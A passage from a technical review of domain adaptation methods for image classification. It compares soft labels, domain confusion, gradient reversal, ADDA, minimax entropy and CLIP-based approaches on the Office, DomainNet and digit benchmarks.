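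The attributes for Office came from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. This helped less, perhaps because the things WordNet groups together don't always look alike. For instance, it classes both bikes and backpacks as containers.

### What hard labels damage

A later experiment helps explain why hard labels do so badly on held-out categories. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, trained a network on one domain of Office-Home, which has 65 categories and four domains, then fine-tuned it on 30 of the categories in another domain. Accuracy on those 30 rose from 61.8% to 88.3%, while accuracy on the other 35 fell from 65.5% to 22.4%. The fall is probably steeper than it would be in the 2015 setting, because fine-tuning used no source images, which would have included examples of the other 35 categories.

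They were surprised to find that the features had not deteriorated. When they ignored the final layer and assigned each image to the category with the nearest average features, accuracy on the 35 absent categories rose slightly, from 73.7% to 75.8%. The final layer could also still distinguish the absent categories from one another when the other categories were excluded. But fine-tuning had lowered the scores of all absent categories by similar amounts, so the network assigned most of their images to one of the 30 labelled categories.

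This suggests a very simple repair, which is to add the same constant $\gamma$ to the score of every absent category:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \left( z_c + \gamma\, \mathbb{1}[c \text{ is absent}] \right)$$

Mai and colleagues chose $\gamma$ without images of the absent categories by treating some of the labelled categories as absent and looking for the value that balanced the accuracy of the two groups. Accuracy on the truly absent categories returned to 63.1%, and accuracy over all 65 categories rose from 63.8% before fine-tuning to 72.2%. These results depend on the choice of $\gamma$, and a second way of estimating it brought accuracy on the absent categories back to only 44.9%.

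Soft labels may work partly in the same way, by keeping the scores of held-out categories from falling. Adding the constant to a network trained on hard labels would therefore be a strong baseline for the 2015 method and would take little compute.

Mai and colleagues also found some evidence that similar categories help each other. They show with a simplified network that fine-tuning shifts the features of an absent category in a similar direction to those of the labelled categories it most resembles. When all the labelled categories were of one kind, such as dogs, fine-tuning helped the absent ones less. The robot's owner would do better to label a few varied objects than several kinds of cup.

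### Matching categories directly

Other researchers used the few target labels to align individual categories instead of whole domains. Motiian, Piccirilli and colleagues (2017), in *Unified Deep Supervised Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, pair each labelled target image with source images. If the two images show the same category, the loss pulls their features together. If they show different categories, it pushes them apart until they are at least a distance $m$ from each other:

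$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f_S - f_T\|^2 \quad \text{(same category)}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\max\left(0,\ m - \|f_S - f_T\|\right)^2 \quad \text{(different categories)}$$

Here $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the features of the source and target image. Because one target image can pair with every source image, even a single label per category provides many training examples. The loss is high when categories are swapped, an error the confusion loss can't detect.

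On the 2015 paper's splits of Office, Motiian and colleagues' method reached 88.2% on Amazon→Webcam and 85.8% on average, compared with 82.7% and 82.2% for the 2015 method. But they used VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, which could account for a good part of the difference. Their source-only baseline was already higher, at 61.2% against 56.5% on Amazon→Webcam, and they give no result for VGG-16 with ordinary training on source and target labels.

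Their test on held-out categories allows a fairer comparison, because the source-only baselines were almost equal there (62.3% and 62.0%). The new method averaged 67.8% and the 2015 method 66.4%, so matching pairs of images seems slightly better than soft labels plus domain confusion.

In *Label Efficient Learning of Transferable Representations across Domains and Tasks*, Luo, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) took on a harder problem, in which the target categories don't appear in the source. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 in photographs of house numbers, then adapted it to handwritten digits from 5 to 9. With two labelled examples per digit, fine-tuning scored 61.2%, and adding a loss that aligns the domains raised this to 70.2%. The full method also trains the network to make each unlabelled target image clearly similar to a few labelled ones, and it reached 91.7%. With five examples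 per digit, domain alignment no longer helped (83.1% against 83.0%), while the full method reached 95.0%.

### Does alignment still help once there are labels?

Darrell and Saenko returned to this question in *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation via Minimax Entropy* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2019). They use "semi-supervised" to mean that every category has one or three labelled target images and the remaining target images are unlabelled, a usage that has since become standard. Their main test used 126 categories and four domains from DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches.

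They compared ordinary training on source and target labels with several alignment methods, including DANN, the gradient-reversal method related to domain confusion. They also introduced a method of their own, minimax entropy (MME). The table gives average accuracy over seven pairs of domains, in %:

| Network | Labels per category | Source + target | DANN | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 44.2 |
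| AlexNet | 3 | 43.4 | 42.4 | 48.2 |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 59.2 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 1 | 56.9 | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 68.9 |

DANN beats ordinary training by at most 1.5 points and in one case falls five points behind. These are single training runs, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign of a reliable benefit. Alignment does better in the same paper's results on Office, where DANN gained between 1.1 and 5.6 points with Amazon as the target. On the same two domain pairs, with three labels per category, the 2015 confusion loss changed accuracy by −0.3 and +0.4 points.

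This is evidence against relying on domain alignment when every category has target labels, and it probably applies to the confusion loss, which is also meant to align domains. It provides little evidence for or against soft labels, because Saito and colleagues didn't test them and every category in their experiments had target labels. Soft labels should matter most when some categories have none.

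MME keeps the adversarial structure of domain confusion but has no domain classifier. It treats the final layer's weights for each category as a prototype, a point that represents the category. Since most labels come from the source, ordinary training leaves the prototypes close to the source images. MME corrects this using the entropy of the network's output on unlabelled target images, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the network is undecided between categories. Training alternates between two goals:

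$$\min_{\theta_C}\ L_C - \lambda H \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\theta_{\text{repr}}}\ L_C + \lambda H$$

The first step raises the entropy, which moves the prototypes towards the target images. The second lowers it by changing the features, so that target images cluster around the prototypes. Both steps matter. When Saito and colleagues only minimized entropy, AlexNet with one label per category scored 29.1%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary training, apparently because the network came to assign high probabilities to wrong categories.

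### Recent work

Current methods make much better use of the unlabelled target images. One of the best recent results is in *A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026), whose method scored 75.7% with one label per category and 77.4% with three on the same DomainNet test with ResNet-34. That is more than 17 points above ordinary training and about nine above MME. The choice of method now matters far more than two extra labels per category, since this method with one label beats ordinary training with three by almost 16 points.

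The method relies on pseudo-labels. The network classifies a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, and if its confidence is high enough, the predicted category becomes the training label for a heavily altered copy. Mistakes can reinforce themselves, because a category the network predicts too often also receives too many pseudo-labels. Hong and colleagues counter this by keeping a running average of the network's confidence in each category and lowering the scores of those it is overconfident in before choosing the pseudo-label. The idea is similar to Mai and colleagues' constant. The network also learns from randomly chosen categories that the image probably doesn't belong to.

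A final component aligns source and target features category by category. In tests on three pairs of Office-Home domains with three labels per category, pseudo-labels with the confidence correction added 9 to 12.5 points to ordinary training, and alignment added another 0.3 or 0.4. Hong and colleagues added alignment last, which may understate its value, but it isn't the main source of the improvement. In their Office-Home comparison, DANN did worse than ordinary training, by 1.1 points with one label per category and 2.7 with three.

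*When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) also offers some theory on how so few labels can be enough. It studies fine-tuning from several adapted starting models. A few labelled examples can guide the choice between candidate models if the candidates differ from a base model in only a few directions, because little is then left to learn from the labels.

All of this work assumes at least one label in every category. The 2015 paper's other setting, where some categories have none, closely resembles domain-adaptive zero-shot learning, which combines a change of domain with categories that lack training examples. For this problem, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Relation-Enhanced CLIP Adapter for Domain Adaptive Zero-Shot Learning*, start from CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, and add a loss that, like soft labels, uses the relations between categories. They report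 the best results so far on two benchmarks.

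## Adaptation without target labels: from domain confusion to ADDA and later benchmarks

Without labeled target images, the soft label loss cannot be used, which leaves only domain confusion from the 2015 method. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) introduced a new method, ADDA, for this setting. It compared ADDA with domain confusion and with gradient reversal, a similar method that another group had developed at about the same time as domain confusion.

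### Gradient reversal

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) proposed a method that, like the 2015 one, trains a domain classifier on the network's features and changes the features so that this classifier fails. Later papers call this method DANN. It is unrelated to the two-layer DaNN in the DDC comparison.

The 2015 method alternates between two losses. Ganin and Lempitsky use only the domain classifier's own loss, $L_D$, and insert a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. This layer passes the features forward unchanged. When training sends derivatives back through the network, the layer multiplies them by $-\lambda$. A single pass then produces opposite updates:

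$$\theta_D \leftarrow \theta_D - \eta \frac{\partial L_D}{\partial \theta_D}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repr}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{repr}} - \eta \left( \frac{\partial L_C}{\partial \theta_{\text{repr}}} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_D}{\partial \theta_{\text{repr}}} \right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The domain classifier gets better at telling the domains apart, while the features change to make its task harder. The domain classifier's signal is noisy early in training, so $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises towards 1. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

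Ganin and Lempitsky also used a stronger domain classifier. The 2015 method's fcD is limited to a flat decision boundary, but their classifier for Office had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which allow a curved one. This classifier could therefore detect differences between domains that remain once the average features match. Ganin and Lempitsky describe DDC as a "first-order" approximation to their approach, a description that also fits the 2015 confusion loss.

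On Amazon→Webcam, gradient reversal reached 67.3%, compared with 59.4% for DDC on the same network. Gradient reversal had some advantage in this comparison because it trained on all the unlabelled target images and DDC did not. It also improved accuracy when the source was SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and the target was MNIST (handwritten digits), but failed to do so in the other direction. Before adaptation, features from a network trained on MNIST separated the two domains much more strongly than features from one trained on SVHN.

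### Three design choices

Tzeng and colleagues distinguish adversarial adaptation methods by three choices. The first is whether the model is generative, producing images from random noise, or discriminative, turning images into features for classification. The second is whether source and target images pass through the same weights, and the third is which adversarial loss trains the features.

| Method | Model | Weights | Adversarial loss |
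|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | discriminative | shared | minimax |
| Domain confusion (2015) | discriminative | shared | confusion |
| CoGAN | generative | unshared | GAN |
| ADDA | discriminative | unshared | GAN |

CoGAN builds on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. It trains one GAN per domain, shares the weights of some layers between them, and trains a classifier on the discriminator's features. The ADDA paper argues that generating images is unnecessary for this task, since the goal is only to classify them.

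Sharing weights halves the number of parameters and guarantees that the features still separate the categories on source images. But one network must then handle both source and target images, which may make training harder. With separate weights, the target network can learn its own low-level features, for example to compensate for a blurry camera, but nothing ensures that its features will separate the categories.

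### How hard each loss pushes

Let $u$ be the domain classifier's score for "source" minus its score for "target", so that the probability of "source" is $q_S = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. For a source image, gradient reversal with $\lambda = 1$ minimizes $\log q_S$, whose derivative with respect to $u$ is $1 - q_S$. The derivative of the confusion loss is $q_S - \tfrac{1}{2}$. When $q_S = 0.99$, gradient reversal pushes $u$ down with a gradient of 0.01, and the confusion loss does so with a gradient of 0.49.

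So gradient reversal is weakest when the domains are easiest to tell apart. The ADDA paper describes this as a serious problem, because the domain classifier learns quickly and the features then receive almost no training signal.

The GAN loss avoids this by training on the wrong domain label. For a target image it is

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = -\log q_S, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{GAN}}}{\partial u} = -(1 - q_S)$$

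The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes a target image's score towards "source".

| Probability of "source" for a target image | Gradient reversal | Confusion | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The GAN loss gives the largest gradient when the domain classifier is confidently right. The confusion loss has zero gradient when the classifier's predicted probability for an image is 0.5, and its gradient reverses direction if the probability moves past that point.

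That difference matters when the features of both domains can change. Suppose both are trained on swapped domain labels. Against a fixed domain classifier, the loss is lowest when the classifier labels source images as target and target images as source. The classifier can then become correct again by flipping its answers, and the features must move back. Tzeng and colleagues say that the GAN loss will oscillate in this way, and that the confusion loss prevents this because its minimum is where the classifier gives each domain a probability of 0.5.

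They report no experiment that shows the oscillation, and there is some evidence that it is not a serious problem in practice. Ganin and Lempitsky tried swapped labels with shared weights and found no significant improvement over gradient reversal, but they don't report that training failed. Gradient reversal should be open to the same objection, since its loss also favours a complete swap when the domain classifier is fixed. It probably works because the features move only a little before the domain classifier responds.

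The comparison also depends on the weights of the losses. The 2015 method multiplies its confusion loss by 0.01, which reduces a gradient of 0.49 to 0.0049. Gradient reversal has a weight of about 1 late in training, so its gradient stays at about 0.01. For confidently classified images, the confusion loss therefore has the larger gradient before weighting but the smaller one with the weights the two groups used.

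### How ADDA trains

ADDA keeps one domain's features still, which removes the reason for oscillation. Training has two stages:

1. Train a source network and a category classifier on the labelled source images with ordinary cross-entropy, then freeze both.
2. Copy the source network's weights into a separate target network. Alternate between training a domain classifier to separate the source network's features from the target network's features, and training the target network with the GAN loss so that the domain classifier takes its features for source features.

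At test time, a target image passes through the target network and then through the category classifier from the first stage.

ADDA continues only the domain confusion half of the 2015 paper. It has no soft label loss, because that loss needs target labels and ADDA assumes there are none. Even if the household robot's owner labeled a few bottles, ADDA would not use those labels.

The second stage also drops the classification loss, which the 2015 method and gradient reversal keep throughout. The target network starts with features that separate the categories, but no loss keeps those categories separate during this stage. If the network began to swap the features of bottles and mugs, the GAN loss would not correct it. Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that a target network with unshared weights can quickly reach a degenerate solution, and they rely on the copied starting weights to prevent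 this.

### ADDA's results

The main tests use digits. USPS is a second collection of handwritten digits, and the table gives accuracy in %.

| Method | MNIST→USPS | USPS→MNIST | SVHN→MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 75.2 | 57.1 | 60.1 |
| Gradient reversal | 77.1 | 73.0 | 73.9 |
| Domain confusion | 79.1 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| CoGAN | 91.2 | 89.1 | did not converge |
| ADDA | 89.4 | 90.1 | 76.0 |

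ADDA beats domain confusion by 8 to 24 points. Its lead over gradient reversal is also large on the first two pairs, but only 2.1 points on SVHN→MNIST, the hardest pair. Gradient reversal's 73.9% on that pair comes from a 2016 paper by Ganin and colleagues, not a new run, and ADDA's score has a margin of ±1.8 points. The 2.1-point lead is therefore weak evidence that ADDA is better on that pair.

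It's also unclear which design choice helped. ADDA differs from domain confusion in both weight sharing and loss, and the paper doesn't test either change alone. ADDA's domain classifier had two hidden layers, and if the domain confusion baseline kept the 2015 method's single-layer classifier, part of the gap could come from that difference.

A harder test used colour photographs as the source and depth images, which record distance, as the target. The researchers cropped objects in 19 categories from indoor scenes, giving 2,186 labelled colour images and 2,401 unlabelled depth images. Adaptation raised accuracy on the depth images from 13.9% to 21.1%, while a network trained on labelled depth images reached 46.8%.

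The individual results show that these figures are percentages of all images classified correctly, although the paper's caption calls them averages over categories. Averaged over the 19 categories, accuracy roughly doubled, from 6.1% to 12.3%. The distinction matters because 611 of the target images are chairs, so a classifier that labelled every image a chair would be right 25.4% of the time, more often than ADDA. It would average only 5.3% over the categories, though, so ADDA did learn something useful about depth images. Before adaptation, the network labelled most images as pillows. Afterwards, its accuracy fell from 58.7% to 29.7% on pillows but rose from 2.9% to 44.7% on counters.

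### A comparison with equal tuning

New methods often look better than old ones because their inventors tune them more carefully. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried to remove this advantage by reimplementing methods from 20 papers. For each method and pair of domains, they tried 100 random settings with each of two feature layers, then averaged five runs with the best setting. They measured accuracy on target images not used in training.

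For Office and Office-Home, they used ResNet-50, a deeper network than AlexNet, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the source. They also tested a small network on MNIST→MNIST-M, where the target digits are blended with patches of colour photographs. "Domain confusion" here means the confusion loss alone (accuracy in %):

| Method | Office | Office-Home | MNIST→MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 81.3 | 62.6 | 57.7 |
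| ADDA | 76.2 | 59.7 | 84.9 |
| Domain confusion | 84.6 | 63.9 | 84.6 |
| MMD | 85.1 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| DANN | 86.7 | 65.7 | 93.8 |
| MCC | 87.9 | 69.8 | 63.1 |

The confusion loss helps on all three, but DANN always does better. On the photographs, the confusion loss also does slightly worse than MMD, the measure it replaced, although this is the more sensitive kernel version of Long and colleagues, not DDC's difference of averages. On Office, the confusion loss adds 9.9 points on Amazon→Webcam but loses 2.2 on Webcam→Amazon.

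The choice of network made more difference than the adaptation method. ResNet-50 scored 81.3% on Office without any adaptation. The 2015 method, which used AlexNet, needed three labeled target images per category to reach 82.2%, although it also had fewer source images.

Aligning the domains with DANN adds 36 points on MNIST-M but only three to five on the photographs. The small digit network had seen only plain MNIST digits, whereas ResNet-50 had learned from ImageNet's varied photographs and probably already ignored many differences between cameras and backgrounds. MCC, which penalizes predictions that confuse categories instead of using a domain classifier, is the best of these methods on photographs but adds little on MNIST-M.

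ADDA's result is the most surprising, since ADDA does worse than no adaptation on both photograph datasets. The missing classification loss is a plausible cause. But Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimizer for every method and the same learning rate for all the networks within a method, and they warn that some methods may need other settings. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, collected published scores, many of them from a public code library, in which ADDA averages 87.3% on Office with ResNet-50, slightly above DANN's 86.1%. The methods had probably also trained on the target images used to compute those scores, but in Musgrave and colleagues' check that raised accuracy by only a point or two. The 11-point gap between the two studies' ADDA scores must therefore come mostly from the implementation or its settings, so neither score is a reliable measure of ADDA's performance.

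All the scores in the table are also optimistic, because Musgrave and colleagues chose the settings using target labels, which are not available in unsupervised adaptation. So they also tested ways of choosing settings without target labels. With the one that suited both methods best, domain confusion lost 3.0 points on average and DANN lost 5.5, about as much as the two methods gained over source-only training on Office (3.3 and 5.4 points). The losses are averaged over 11 pairs of domains, including the digits, so the comparison is only approximate, but much of the benefit on Office could disappear in practice.

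Researchers had mostly avoided this problem by using the target labels. Musgrave and colleagues examined 35 official code releases and found that 30 used all the target labels to choose settings. They point out that a user with some target labels would do better to train on them, which is what the method in the 2015 paper does.

### Large pretrained models

Better pretrained networks have continued to shrink the gains from adaptation. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) tested adaptation methods on several networks of similar size, all pretrained on ImageNet. On the shift from photographs to clip art in DomainNet, the best method improved on source-only training by a relative 20% with ResNet-50, but by only 7% with Swin, a more recent transformer. Swin without adaptation scored 55.5%, compared with 54.5% for the best adapted ResNet-50.

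The settings came from the original papers and may not suit newer networks, so tuning could make the gains somewhat larger. Alignment also remained competitive with other kinds of adaptation. On this shift, the best method with Swin was CDAN, a 2018 variant of DANN whose domain classifier also receives the network's category predictions.

With a quarter of the unlabelled target images, every method came within about a point of its accuracy with all of them. Kalluri and colleagues found that the domain classifier's accuracy also levels off at about a quarter of the data, and suggest this could explain why methods that rely on a domain classifier stop improving.

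The highest average Office score that Diniz and colleagues collected is 95.3%, for PMTrans on a larger Swin network. Much of its lead over DANN's 86.1% probably comes from the network, since Kalluri and colleagues found that PMTrans did worse than CDAN on DomainNet when both used the same network.

Another approach takes knowledge from CLIP, the model trained on images and text. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *COSMO*, adapt a ResNet-50 without access to the source images, which rules out a domain classifier because it needs images from both domains. For each target image, they combine the predictions of the source-trained network and CLIP, giving more weight to the more confident one. Both models then learn from the combined prediction. The table gives accuracy on Office by target domain, in %:

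| Method | Amazon | DSLR | Webcam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, source only | 60.6 | 89.0 | 85.9 | 78.5 |
| CLIP, no training on Office | 77.3 | 81.3 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Best method without CLIP | 75.6 | 98.5 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| COSMO | 83.7 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 92.7 |

CLIP alone is only about a point better on average than the source-trained ResNet-50, but the two make different mistakes. Combining their predictions gives 87.3% before any adaptation. Using a version of CLIP with smaller image patches raises COSMO's final average to 93.0%. Nearly all the remaining errors are on Amazon images, some of which have faulty labels, so Office may no longer be very useful for distinguishing good methods.

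Adaptation is still useful now that CLIP exists. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) reports that its adapted networks beat unadapted CLIP on every task tested. But adaptation now consists largely of learning from a big model's predictions. A 2025 survey, *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation*, describes the same move towards using prior knowledge.

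Aligning the domains can also do harm when the features are already good. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) trained on two Office domains at a time and adapted to the third. With DSLR as the target, source-only training scored 99.4%, while one method that aligned the domains without target labels scored 91.4%. Most of the other methods without target labels also lost accuracy on DSLR and Webcam, although the paper's own method improved on all three domains. These methods match distributions directly using optimal transport, so their results are only indirect evidence about domain classifiers. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that naively applying a method like DANN to CLIP may make the model forget much of what it learned in pretraining.

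Neither Kalluri and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested the 2015 confusion loss, so its value on these models is uncertain. It would probably add little on ordinary photographs, given how much DANN's similar loss depends on the network. Alignment may be more useful when it matches features to those of a large, fixed model. For object detection in street scenes, *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) pulls the features of both domains towards those of DINOv2, a large, frozen image model. ADDA also aligned features to a frozen network, but that network had learned its categories from the source domain alone.
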